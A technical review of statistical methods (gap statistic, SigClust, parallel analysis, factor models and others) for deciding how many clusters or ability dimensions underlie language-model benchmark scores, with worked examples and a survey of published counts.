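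Giancarlo, Scaturro and Utro (2008), in *Computational cluster validation for microarray data analysis*, tried the gap statistic on six sets of gene data, four of which had between 38 and 112 rows. The data had known or generally accepted classes, but the gap statistic often gave an answer of one cluster. Most of the curves had a second peak at or near the right number. For 38 leukemia patients with three types of the disease, one curve peaked at one and again at four. Giancarlo and colleagues saw no clear advantage for any reference on the smaller data sets, although Tibshirani and colleagues had found the aligned box clearly better in simulations. An answer of one from a few dozen tasks is therefore weak evidence that there are no clusters. Looking at the whole curve can help, but the researcher must then judge by eye again.

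Groups of unequal size are also hard to detect. Mohajer and colleagues placed two bell-shaped groups 5 standard deviations apart in two dimensions. The gap statistic found both only when the larger group had less than about six times as many points as the smaller one. With W(k) in place of its logarithm, the limit was about two times. When one group is much larger, the overall mean lies close to most of the points, so W(1) is already fairly small and separating the groups reduces it less.

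A rough formula shows what this means for rare kinds of task. On a line, ignoring overlap and chance, the gap favors two groups over one only if

q(1 − q)d² > 3

where q is the smaller group's share of the tasks and d is the distance between the group means in standard deviations. At d = 5, the smaller group needs about 14 percent of the tasks, which again is a ratio of about six to one. If only 5 of 100 tasks concern cyberattacks, they would have to lie about 8 standard deviations from the rest. A gap statistic computed on a broad set of tasks could easily miss a small group of dangerous ones, even if it forms a real cluster.

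### Comparing with a single bell curve

SigClust, a test that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) as its reference instead of a box. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable here. Shen, Bhamidi and Liu (2024) point out in *Statistical Significance of Clustering with Multidimensional Scaling* that if a researcher cuts a single bell curve in two, a t-test will show a significant difference between the halves, because the cut created it.

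SigClust avoids this by clustering the simulated data the same way as the real data. The researcher splits the tasks into two groups with k-means and computes the *cluster index*, W(2)/W(1). The researcher then fits a single Gaussian to the tasks, simulates hundreds or thousands of data sets from it, and splits each of those in two. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose cluster index is lower than the real one.

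Fitting the Gaussian is difficult when there are few tasks. With 60 models, its covariance matrix, which describes how the models' scores vary together, has 1,830 separate entries. But rotating the data doesn't change the distances between tasks, so SigClust needs only the matrix's 60 eigenvalues. It assumes that a few are large and the rest reflect equal amounts of noise. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) improves the estimates of the large ones.

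The fitted Gaussian keeps the main correlations, as the simulations in *M3C* do, so SigClust avoids the false clusters that an unaligned box creates. However, it can still wrongly detect two groups when the data evenly fill a line. The cluster index is 0.25 for an even spread and 0.36 for a bell curve, so with 100 evenly spread tasks SigClust would reject a single group at the 5 percent level in about 98 percent of samples. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) acknowledges that evenly spread data may not count as one cluster under SigClust's definition.

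Shen and colleagues defend the Gaussian as a cautious choice, because many other single-peaked distributions have a higher cluster index and so are less likely to produce false clusters. This doesn't hold for an even spread, whose index is lower. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) instead proposes a single-peaked reference that need not be bell-shaped.

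SigClust can also miss real clusters. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) gives an example in which the standard test fails to confirm a small outlying group. Shen and colleagues describe another weakness, which they credit to *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019). If the groups are separated along one dimension but the data vary most along another, k-means splits the data along the dimension with the most variance, and the separation hardly affects the cluster index. This could happen if tasks differ mostly in difficulty while cyberattack tasks stand apart along a dimension with less variance. Shen and colleagues therefore also compute the index along each dimension separately and keep the lowest value. They do the same for the simulated data so the comparison stays fair.

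The basic test only distinguishes one group from more than one. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends it to estimate the number of groups by testing successive splits in a tree of clusters. However, evenly spread tasks could pass as separate groups at each split.

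## What has clustering found in the tasks that models perform?

Published clusterings of language-model tasks contain from five to several hundred groups. The researchers set the number themselves in nearly every case, and no published study appears to have used clustering stability or the gap statistic to choose it. The groups also depend heavily on whether researchers compare tasks by which models succeed at them, by signals inside a single model, or by the tasks' wording.

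### Seven groups of function-calling tasks

The most detailed clustering based on scores is the one that Sha and Zhao made of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They computed the rank correlation r between every pair of its 20 categories across 109 models and used 1 − |r| as the distance, so two categories that correlate at 0.9 are 0.1 apart. They then used hierarchical clustering, merging the closest groups step by step, with the distance between two groups set to the average distance between their members. The seven groups were:

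| Group | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| Choosing and combining several tools | 6 |
| Conversations over several turns | 5 |
| Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript | 3 |
| Web search | 2 |
| Format sensitivity | 1 |
| Irrelevance detection | 1 |
| Live irrelevance | 1 |

(The published list adds up to 19, so one category is missing.)

Hierarchical clustering merges the 20 categories step by step into a single group, and the researcher sets the number of groups by deciding where to cut the resulting tree. Sha and Zhao give no rule for their cut, and a slightly different one could have given six or eight groups. They also don't check whether the same groups appear with a different sample of models.

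Irrelevance detection and live irrelevance each form their own group, although both test whether a model detects that none of the available tools fits a request. Live irrelevance uses requests from real users, and it correlates negatively with most other categories. Models that are better at calling tools therefore tend to be worse at not calling one when none fits. This may reflect how readily a model calls tools more than a separate ability. The correlations are probably weak, because the clustering distance ignores the sign of r and a strong negative correlation would have put live irrelevance in one of the larger groups.

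The benchmark can have both seven groups and an effective dimensionality of 1.5, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 21 categories in seven groups of three, and that categories correlate at 0.95 within a group and at 0.80 between groups. Cutting the tree at any distance between 0.05 and 0.20 gives exactly seven groups, because correlations are higher within groups than between them. But even categories in different groups correlate strongly, so the first principal component accounts for 82 percent of the variance and the effective dimensionality is 1.5.

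The difference between category scores and single questions also matters in the real benchmark. Live irrelevance counted as much as any other category in the clustering, but an unusual category hardly affects the effective dimensionality of 1.5 for single questions if it supplies few of the 1,000 questions, or if nearly all models get its questions right. Across categories, the effective dimensionality must be at least 1.6, because the second component accounts for 26 percent of the variance. When Sha and Zhao also subtracted each model's average score, which removes most of the difference between strong and weak models, the figure for single questions rose from 1.5 to 3.6.

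### Coding tasks that share a library

Topic labels are a poor guide to which tasks belong together. Sha and Zhao checked whether tasks that use the same software library behave alike, using the results of 153 models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks. The effective dimensionality was about 18 for a sample of 100 tasks that all use pandas, a data analysis library, and about 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries. It was about 10 for the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of success and failure.

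They also compared tasks in pairs and found a correlation of only 0.06 between how much two tasks' libraries overlapped and how closely the tasks' results agreed. Library overlap, difference in difficulty and length of solution together explained 10.6 percent of the variation in the correlations between tasks.

Sha and Zhao attribute the rest of the variation to the logical structure of the tasks, such as the algorithms they require. That is plausible, but they didn't measure this structure, and some of the variation must be chance. With 153 models, the correlations between unrelated tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the average size of the correlations in BigCodeBench is only 0.13. One component does separate web-scraping tasks from data-analysis tasks, which use different libraries. But it accounts for only 1.2 percent of the variance, and components this small changed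 when Sha and Zhao used a different half of the models.

### How other researchers chose the number

Researchers often cluster tasks for a practical purpose and pick a convenient number of groups. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes grouping tests by 23,000 scores from 70 other models. The developers wanted groups that matched the way they adjust training data, so they chose by hand where to divide the clusters. They then moved some tasks to keep each group to a single format, and split the multiple-choice tests into science and non-science. These choices, together with the scores, produced six groups that the scores alone would not have: the two multiple-choice groups, open question answering, mathematics, writing code and filling gaps in code.

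To pick a representative subset of tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) used k-means to sort them into five groups, mainly by how well models assess their own answers. It chose the number of groups by looking at a tree of the tasks.

Some studies check their clusters in ways that don't test the number of clusters. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) clustered benchmarks by the scores of 52 small models and got similar results from four different merging rules. But all four rules used the same scores, so they could agree on groups that would disappear with other models. *AlgoTrace* (2025) clustered internal signals from models solving reasoning problems and settled on 50 "algorithmic primitives" after comparing several numbers of clusters. The results for 50 and 100 clusters correlated at more than 0.98, which suggests that the choice hardly matters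 in that range but doesn't show that there are 50 primitives.

*FailureScope* tested its 25 clusters by shuffling the results while keeping the cluster labels fixed, which makes the test weaker than it looks. The clustering algorithm set those labels to fit the real results, so they should fit the shuffled results worse even if the real data have no gaps between clusters. A fairer test would run the clustering on each shuffled data set, as SigClust does with its simulated data.

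*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the gap statistic, but to group models instead of tasks. Zhu clustered 409 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, using factor scores from nine benchmarks. The gap kept rising with the number of clusters, so Zhu set it aside as inconclusive. A reference box not aligned with the data could explain the rise, but Zhu doesn't say which kind of box was used.

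The silhouette score was highest for two groups with all three clustering algorithms that Zhu tried, at values between 0.47 and 0.50. One group contained 302 weaker and mostly older models, and the other contained 107 stronger and mostly newer ones. This isn't evidence of a gap between the groups, because points spread evenly along a line also score highest when split in two, at about 0.63, compared with about 0.59 for three groups and 0.57 for four.

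Zhu also clustered 12 benchmarks by their correlations. Ten grouped together, although they range from physics problems to paid professional work. The other two were τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in conversations, and IFBench, which tests instruction-following. Sha and Zhao had likewise found that an instruction-following test, IFEval, overlapped least with the rest of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Because the two analyses used different models and benchmarks, together they are stronger evidence than either alone that instruction-following is somewhat distinct from the other abilities tested.

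### Clusters based on gradients

Another approach is to look for predictions that use the same parts of a single model. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used it to investigate why models improve smoothly with size even though some skills seem to appear suddenly. They propose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, called *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and the k-th piece is useful with a frequency proportional to

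k^−(α+1)

Once a model has learned n pieces, its remaining avoidable error is proportional to the combined frequency of the pieces it hasn't learned, which is roughly n^−α. The total error therefore falls smoothly even though the model learns each piece all at once.

If this theory is right, the number of abilities depends on the model's size and has no natural limit. For Pythia, a family of open models, Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083. At that rate, a model would need about 4,200 times as many pieces to halve its avoidable error.

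To find the pieces, the researchers selected 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with more than 90 percent confidence. For each token they computed the gradient, which lists how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Tokens whose gradients point in similar directions probably depend on the same weights, so they clustered the tokens by the angle between each pair of gradients.

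Michaud and colleagues used 400 clusters for their examples and tried many other values, since they could not know the right number. Many clusters made sense. One involved continuing a numerical sequence, and another, in a model trained on children's stories, involved adding a comma after phrases such as "all of a sudden". Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, so they partly reflect the text. Partly to reduce this problem, the researchers left out the weights that convert tokens to and from the model's internal signals. After reading the examples, they judged that the tokens in a cluster usually also had a common reason behind them.

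They also compared the sizes of the clusters with the theory, which predicts a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot of size against rank. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But on artificial data with 500 known subtasks and a true slope of −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. An error of 0.3 on data built to fit the theory makes the rough agreement on real text weak evidence. The comparison also can't show how many clusters there are, because they measured the slope by combining the curves for many values of K, the number of clusters.

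The method assumes that each prediction depends on only one piece. Michaud and colleagues call this "likely unrealistic", because predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes. They also acknowledge that a smooth process may explain the improvement more simply than discrete pieces.

Later work has supported some of these doubts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied variants of the method to the same small model. Closer analysis showed that two of its example clusters each combined several mechanisms, though each had seemed to represent only one. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) decomposes the gradients of training examples into 500 components and scores how coherent each one is. Only five scored above 0.5, all for formulaic tasks such as grammar editing and simple arithmetic, and 457 scored below 0.1. The components reflected the kind of response required rather than its subject, much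 as the coding results did.

Other findings fit the idea of discrete skills better. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) clusters tokens by how the model's error on them changes during training. After splitting these changes into separate directions, it finds sudden improvements that the smooth curves for single tokens had hidden. Frequency may not be the only thing that determines the order of learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Michaud and colleagues also suggested that some pieces might depend on others.

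### Clusters based on wording

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, grouped tasks by the meaning of their descriptions. They had GPT-4o propose and attempt 5,000 tasks, and kept the 1,330 that GPT-4o, given another prompt, judged new and interesting. A separate model converted a short text about each task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers used t-SNE to reduce the embeddings to a two-dimensional map. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats crowded regions as clusters, then found 25 clusters on the map.

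These groups reflect almost nothing but wording. The text gave each task's name, description, intended ability, estimated difficulty and an example, and only its last line recorded whether the tested model had succeeded. Lu and colleagues repeated the process with other models:

| Model that wrote the tasks | Model tested | Tasks kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
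| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Testing a much weaker model barely changed the number of clusters, but using a different model, Claude, to write the tasks nearly doubled it. This is probably in part because Claude produced more than twice as many tasks, while the minimum cluster size stayed at 16. Its clusters included 24 tasks on quantum-inspired music, which reflect Claude's choice of topics more than GPT-4o's abilities.

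Lu and colleagues didn't test whether 25 was the right number of clusters. A t-SNE map keeps close neighbors together but can create gaps that the original data do not have, and HDBSCAN may then put tasks on either side of a gap into separate clusters. In three shorter runs with different random seeds, the tasks covered similar parts of the map. This suggests that GPT-4o writes similar tasks each time, but it doesn't show that they form 25 groups.

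The clusters can still help locate weaknesses. GPT-4o succeeded at 55 percent of the tasks in the advanced mathematics cluster and all the tasks in the legal cluster, according to the automated scoring. To find out whether the two clusters depend on the same ability, researchers would have to give the tasks to many models and see whether the models that do well on one cluster also do well on the other.

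## How do factor tests decide how many dimensions there are?

Factor tests count the directions along which models differ, whether or not the tasks form clusters. Scores on six tasks almost always have six components, so most of the tests are rules for deciding which components are large enough to keep.

### Two abilities that resemble one

Suppose many models attempt three coding tasks and three law tasks. Scores on any two tasks in the same subject correlate at 0.8, and scores on any coding task correlate with scores on any law task at 0.6.

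The common factor model assumes that tasks correlate only because they depend on the same factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, write it for the scores of language models as

R = LLᵀ + Ψ

where R is the correlation matrix, L is the table of loadings, Lᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and Ψ has each task's own variance on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. To get the correlation between two tasks, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add up the products. Because Ψ is zero off the diagonal, the factors must account for every correlation between different tasks.

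This version assumes that the factors are uncorrelated. If they can correlate, the model becomes R = LΦLᵀ + Ψ, where Φ contains the correlations between factors. Two abilities, coding and law, then fit the example exactly if they correlate at 0.75 and each task has a loading of 0.89 on its own ability. Two tasks in the same subject correlate at 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.8, and a coding task and a law task correlate at 0.89 × 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.6. The remaining 0.2 of each task's variance is unique to that task. A single factor can't produce these correlations, because loadings high enough to give 0.8 within both subjects would also give 0.8 between them.

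Principal components leave out Ψ. The first component here is the sum of all six tasks, and its eigenvalue is the total of any row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 4.4. The second component is coding minus law, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.8. The other four components compare tasks on the same subject, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The first component therefore accounts for 4.4/6, or 73 percent, of the variance, even though the scores come from two abilities.

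Maimon and colleagues point out that rotating the factors gives a different table of loadings that fits equally well. We could describe the same six tasks with one factor on which they all load at 0.84 and another on which coding tasks load at 0.32 and law tasks at −0.32. There are still two factors, but we would now interpret them as general skill and a contrast between coding and law, rather than as coding and law.

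Components can also misrepresent what each dimension contains. In simulations by de Winter and Dodou, component loadings were higher and more stable than factor loadings, but they matched the true loadings less well when the number of factors was wrong.

### Rules that use only the eigenvalues

The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because each task contributes a variance of 1 and a dimension worth keeping should account for more variance than a single task. In the example, only the first component passes.

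The second component fails because there are too few tasks on each subject. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, give a formula for factors that correlate at ρ and have J tasks each, all with the same loading a. Every eigenvalue after the first that belongs to a factor equals

1 + (J − 1)a² − Jρa²

The second eigenvalue is above 1 only if ρ is less than (J − 1)/J, whatever the loading. With three tasks per ability, the limit is 0.67, so the Kaiser rule fails to separate two abilities that correlate at 0.75, even with an unlimited number of models. With five tasks per ability, the limit rises to 0.8, the second eigenvalue becomes 1.2, and the rule counts two abilities.

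The rule can also count too many dimensions, because chance correlations push about half of the eigenvalues above 1 even when the tasks are unrelated. With J unrelated tasks and n models, the largest eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(J/n))², provided J and n are both fairly large. Maimon and colleagues applied the rule to a table of 44 tasks and 60 models. For unrelated tasks, a table of that shape would have a largest eigenvalue of about 3.4, so a limit of 1 is far too low.

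A *scree plot* shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher looks for the point where the curve levels off. This judgment can be subjective. In the example, the steepest drop, from 4.4 to 0.8, comes after the first component, which suggests one dimension, but the curve levels off only from the third component onward, which suggests two.

Other researchers keep enough components to reach a chosen share of the variance. Here the first component accounts for 73 percent, the first two for 87 percent and the first three for 90 percent, so a threshold of 70 percent gives one dimension, 85 percent gives two and 90 percent gives three. The thresholds are conventions, and the method provides no basis for choosing among them.

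### Comparing the scores with shuffled scores

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed limit of 1 with the eigenvalues of random data. The version that shuffles the real scores works like this:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real score matrix.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every task keeps the same set of scores, but they now belong to random models, so any remaining correlations are due to chance.
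3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest shuffled ones, the second with the second, and so on.
5. Stop at the first real eigenvalue that doesn't exceed its shuffled counterparts, and keep the dimensions before it.

Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of the corresponding eigenvalues from random data. Many researchers now use the stricter 95th percentile. When there are few models, parallel analysis can set a much higher threshold than the Kaiser rule. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the second eigenvalue across six benchmarks was 1.49, which passed the Kaiser rule but fell short of the 1.92 that parallel analysis required.

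With 100 models and six tasks, the second eigenvalue of shuffled data is about 1.2. The example's second eigenvalue is 0.8, so parallel analysis keeps one dimension. Testing more models on the same six tasks wouldn't change this, because the shuffled value falls toward 1, never to 0.8. Adding tasks can help. With five per ability, the example's second eigenvalue would be 1.2, which would usually exceed the shuffled value with 1,000 models, though not with 100.

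A common-factor version of parallel analysis first removes the variance specific to each task. It replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of the variance that the task shares with the others. A common estimate is the proportion of the task's variance that the other tasks predict, which is 0.72 here. The eigenvalues become 4.1, 0.5 and four of about −0.1. Shuffled data for 100 models, treated the same way, have a second eigenvalue of about 0.25, so this version usually keeps both abilities. With very large numbers of models, however, the random eigenvalues shrink toward zero, and the test can keep factors too small to matter.

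### How a large factor hides a small one

The component version misses the second ability because shuffling also removes the first factor. In the real data, the first component accounts for 4.4 of the 6 units of variance, leaving 1.6 for the other five, an average of 0.32 each. The second component accounts for 0.8, which is 2.5 times that average. In the shuffled data, no component is nearly as large as 4.4, so much more variance is left for the second one. The comparison with shuffled scores is therefore fair for the first eigenvalue but becomes less fair with each later one.

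Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that when there are many tasks and each factor affects many of them, parallel analysis finds the factors clearly above the noise and leaves out those clearly below it. The proof doesn't cover tables with far more models than tasks, such as the Open LLM Leaderboard with its 4,576 models and six benchmarks. Dobriban expects the method to miss some smaller factors in such tables, because shuffling a column keeps the variance that came from the factors, which the method then counts as noise.

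A very large factor can cause the same problem even when there are many columns. In *Deterministic parallel analysis*, Dobriban and Owen (2019) simulated data with 500 rows, 300 columns and two factors, and tested a version of the method that calculates the noise level instead of shuffling. They kept the smaller factor fixed and made the larger one stronger. The method found the smaller factor reliably at first, began to miss it when the larger one was about five times as strong, and missed it consistently at nearly seven times. They give students' overall ability in educational testing as a typical example of such a large factor. A strong general factor in language models' scores could hide narrower abilities in the same way.

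They suggest subtracting each factor from the data after finding it, then recalculating the noise level. This recovered the hidden factors in their simulations, but it can keep far too many factors, because each subtraction lowers the limit that the next factor must exceed. They tried four versions on 9,730 genetic markers from 1,043 people. Ordinary parallel analysis kept 212 factors, and the version without shuffling kept 122. The version with subtraction kept 1,042, the largest number possible. A stricter version, which subtracts a factor only if the data are good enough to estimate it accurately, kept four, although plots showed structure in at least the first eight.

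Braeken and van Assen's *empirical Kaiser criterion* adjusts the limit without subtracting anything. It multiplies the average variance per remaining component by (1 + √(J/n))², where J is now the total number of tasks. For the second component in the example, with 100 models, the limit is 0.32 × 1.55, or about 0.5. The eigenvalue of 0.8 is above this limit, but the criterion also requires every eigenvalue it keeps to be above 1, so it still keeps only one dimension.

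They add the extra requirement for a good reason: without it, the criterion can find too many factors. In their example with four true factors, two pairs of questions also shared something else, as similarly worded questions do. With unlimited data, the criterion found 14 factors without the requirement and the correct four with it. A rule sensitive enough to separate two closely related abilities will often also pick up accidental similarities between tests.

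### Testing what the factors leave unexplained

We can check whether the tasks still correlate after we remove a dimension, rather than measure how large the dimension is. Velicer (1976), in *Determining the Number of Components from the Matrix of Partial Correlations*, proposed removing components one at a time. After each removal, the researcher computes the correlations between what is left of the tasks, squares them and takes the average. The researcher then keeps the number of components whose removal gives the lowest average.

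The average falls as long as the removed components contain variance that several tasks share. Once only task-specific variance remains, removing another component takes a little variance from several tasks at once, which creates new correlations between them and raises the average. In the example, the average is 0.47 before any removal, 0.18 after one component, 0.10 after two and at least 0.20 after three, so Velicer's test keeps two components.

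*Exploratory graph analysis* (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) estimates the number of factors by building a network of tasks and counting the groups in it. It first estimates the partial correlation between each pair of tasks, which is the correlation that remains when the scores on all the other tasks are held constant. A penalty sets the weakest links to exactly zero. The method tries 100 penalty strengths and selects the one that best balances fit and simplicity. An algorithm called walktrap then groups tasks together if a random walk along the links tends to stay among them.

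In the example, the partial correlation is 0.40 between two tasks on the same subject and only 0.05 between tasks on different subjects. The network falls into two groups, so the method counts two factors. This works because each task depends on one ability. If tasks mixed two abilities in every proportion, they would form a continuous network, and the number of groups could differ from the number of factors.

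In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies a model in advance, including which tasks depend on which factors, then estimates the loadings and checks how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. To choose the number of factors, the researcher can fit models with one factor, two factors and so on, and keep the model with the fewest factors that fits well enough.

The best single-factor model of the example predicts a correlation of 0.68 for every pair of tasks. That is 0.12 too low for pairs from the same subject and 0.08 too high for pairs from different subjects. A common measure of misfit, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), divides the overall discrepancy by the model's degrees of freedom and takes the square root. This model has nine degrees of freedom, which is the 15 correlations minus the six loadings. Its RMSEA is 0.33, far above the 0.08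 that researchers often accept as a limit. The two-factor model fits perfectly, so the count is two.

A chi-square test instead checks whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce. It detects smaller misfits as the number of models grows, so with thousands of models it will reject almost any simple description of real scores. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes each additional loading or correlation, and the researcher keeps the number of factors with the best BIC.

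### What effective dimensionality measures

Effective dimensionality has no stopping rule. In the example it is 36 / (4.4² + 0.8² + 4 × 0.2²), or about 1.8. For a correlation matrix, the same number can be calculated without any eigenvalues:

effective dimensionality = J / (1 + (J − 1)m)

Here J is the number of tasks and m is the average squared correlation between different tasks, which is 0.472 in the example. It doesn't matter which tasks correlate with which. A value near 2 is not evidence of two abilities, because six tasks that all correlate at 0.69 also have an effective dimensionality of 1.8, although a single factor explains their correlations completely. Adding more tasks that correlate at 0.69 with all the others would raise the figure toward 2.1, still with one factor.

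It also depends heavily on how noisy the task scores are. Suppose each task contains fewer questions, and the extra random error doubles the variance of its scores. Every correlation between tasks is then half as large, 0.4 within subjects and 0.3 between them, but the two abilities still correlate at 0.75. The eigenvalues become 2.7, 0.9 and four of 0.6. The table compares the results, assuming 100 models for parallel analysis and exact correlations for everything else.

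| Method | Original tests | Noisier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser rule | 1 | 1 |
| 85 percent of variance | 2 | 5 |
| Parallel analysis, components | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel analysis, common factors | 2 | 1 |
| Velicer's test | 2 | 1 |
| Factor models with RMSEA below 0.08 | 2 | 2 |
| Clustering by correlation | 2 | 2 |
| Effective dimensionality | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Noise raises the counts from the variance threshold and effective dimensionality, because both include the variance of single tasks. It lowers the counts from Velicer's test and the common-factor version of parallel analysis, because the second ability becomes harder to distinguish from chance. The RMSEA still rejects one factor, but only narrowly, at 0.09 compared with 0.33 before. Comparing the counts from two sets of benchmarks can therefore be misleading if one set is much noisier than the other.

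### How accurate the tests are in simulations

Simulations can measure how accurate these tests are because the researcher knows how many factors went into the data. In 1986, William Zwick and Wayne Velicer compared the Kaiser rule, the scree plot, parallel analysis, Velicer's test and an older significance test by Bartlett. Parallel analysis and Velicer's test were generally the most accurate. The scree plot was usually right but variable, Bartlett's test was worse, and the Kaiser rule severely overestimated the number of components. According to Dobriban and Owen's summary, about 65 percent of parallel analysis's errors were overestimates.

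Later simulations paid more attention to factors that correlate strongly, as mental abilities do. Golino and Epskamp generated 32,000 data sets of right-or-wrong questions, with 100 to 5,000 people in each and five or ten questions per factor. They used a common-factor version of parallel analysis. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each method found the right number of factors:

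| Method | Two factors, uncorrelated | Two factors, correlated at 0.7 | Four factors, uncorrelated | Four factors, correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser rule | 100 | 52 | 99 | 39 |
| Velicer's test | 99 | 48 | 32 | 8 |
| BIC | 99 | 78 | 95 | 39 |
| Parallel analysis | 99 | 94 | 100 | 40 |
| Exploratory graph analysis | 98 | 91 | 95 | 71 |

Exploratory graph analysis did best in the hardest case, but it did worse in small samples than its averages suggest. With 100 people and four uncorrelated factors, it found the correct number of factors in 75 percent of data sets, compared with 98 percent for parallel analysis. With two factors correlated at 0.7, the figures were 62 and 77 percent. Many score matrices for language models have about 100 rows or fewer, so the small-sample results are often more relevant.

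The Kaiser rule probably did poorly with correlated factors because it was applied to common-factor eigenvalues instead of component eigenvalues. With five questions per factor and a correlation of 0.7 between factors, it never found both factors in samples of 1,000 or more. Braeken and van Assen's formula gives a second component eigenvalue of about 1.25 for this case, which should pass the rule's cutoff of 1. But Golino and Epskamp took the eigenvalues from their parallel analysis, and if those were common-factor eigenvalues, the second would be about 0.75 and would fail. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* reports that, in data with four factors, the Kaiser rule gave too many dimensions with component eigenvalues and tended to give too few with factor eigenvalues. Studies that use the rule should therefore report which eigenvalues they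 used.

Braeken and van Assen concentrated on factors with only three to five variables each, in samples of 100 to 500 people. They varied the number of factors, the correlations between them and the reliability of the measurements, for a total of 720 combinations. Averaged over all combinations, the empirical Kaiser criterion gave the correct number of factors about 73 percent of the time, the original Kaiser rule 69 percent and the component version of parallel analysis 60 percent. In one case with 500 people and three factors correlated at 0.5, the empirical criterion gave the correct number in 97 percent of data sets and parallel analysis in 17 percent.

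Benchmark collections for language models often include only a few tests of each ability, and the scores correlate strongly. In these simulations, the component version of parallel analysis tends to miss factors under such conditions, so when it gives one dimension for a benchmark collection, there may still be two or three closely related abilities. For the same reason, a result of several dimensions is harder to dismiss. But the simulations all use independent rows, while a table of language models often contains many variants of the same model.

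Newer methods compare the real data with simulated data that do contain factors. To test for a second factor, for example, the researcher fits a one-factor model, simulates data from it and checks whether the real second eigenvalue is larger than the simulated ones. This approach avoids the unfair comparison with shuffled scores, and it did about as well as Braeken and van Assen's own criterion in their hardest cases. Goretzko and Ruscio (2023) report in *The comparison data forest* that a machine-learning program trained on many simulated data sets with known numbers of factors was even more accurate, although it needs much more computing time.

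No method has become the standard. *How many factors to retain in exploratory factor analysis* (2025), a review in *Psychological Methods*, recommends choosing a test to suit the data and warns against relying on overly simple rules. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026) compares 15 methods by simulation and describes the choice as still difficult, especially for large factor models.

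Different tests can give very different counts for the same data. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) started with 103 questionnaire items. The Kaiser rule gave eight factors and parallel analysis gave six. The paper kept two, because the eigenvalues fell from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third and then leveled off. Taking a vote among several tests doesn't always settle the count either. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, took such a vote for a personality questionnaire whose items they had compared by wording. The vote was tied between five and six factors, and the tie-breaking rule in their software gave five.

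## What numbers have these tests given for language models?

Published counts of the factors behind language models' scores run from one to eight. Parallel analysis of general benchmarks usually gives a low number. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used it in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and found a single factor behind the scores of 156 models. Higher numbers mostly come from looser rules or from researchers who chose the number themselves, as Huang and Gu (2026) did in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*.

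Some of the numbers are by-products of other work. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict how well larger models would do. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, were building a test of Danish. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* grew out of an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one score.

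| Study | Models | Tasks | How the researchers chose the number | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Structure specified in advance | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Share of variance, no test | 3 |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | Parallel analysis and Kaiser rule | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85 percent of variance | 8 |
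| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | Parallel analysis | 1, and a borderline second |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis, Kaiser rule and scree plot | 1 |
| Huang and Gu | 5,055 | 858 questions | Stability and ease of interpretation | 3 |

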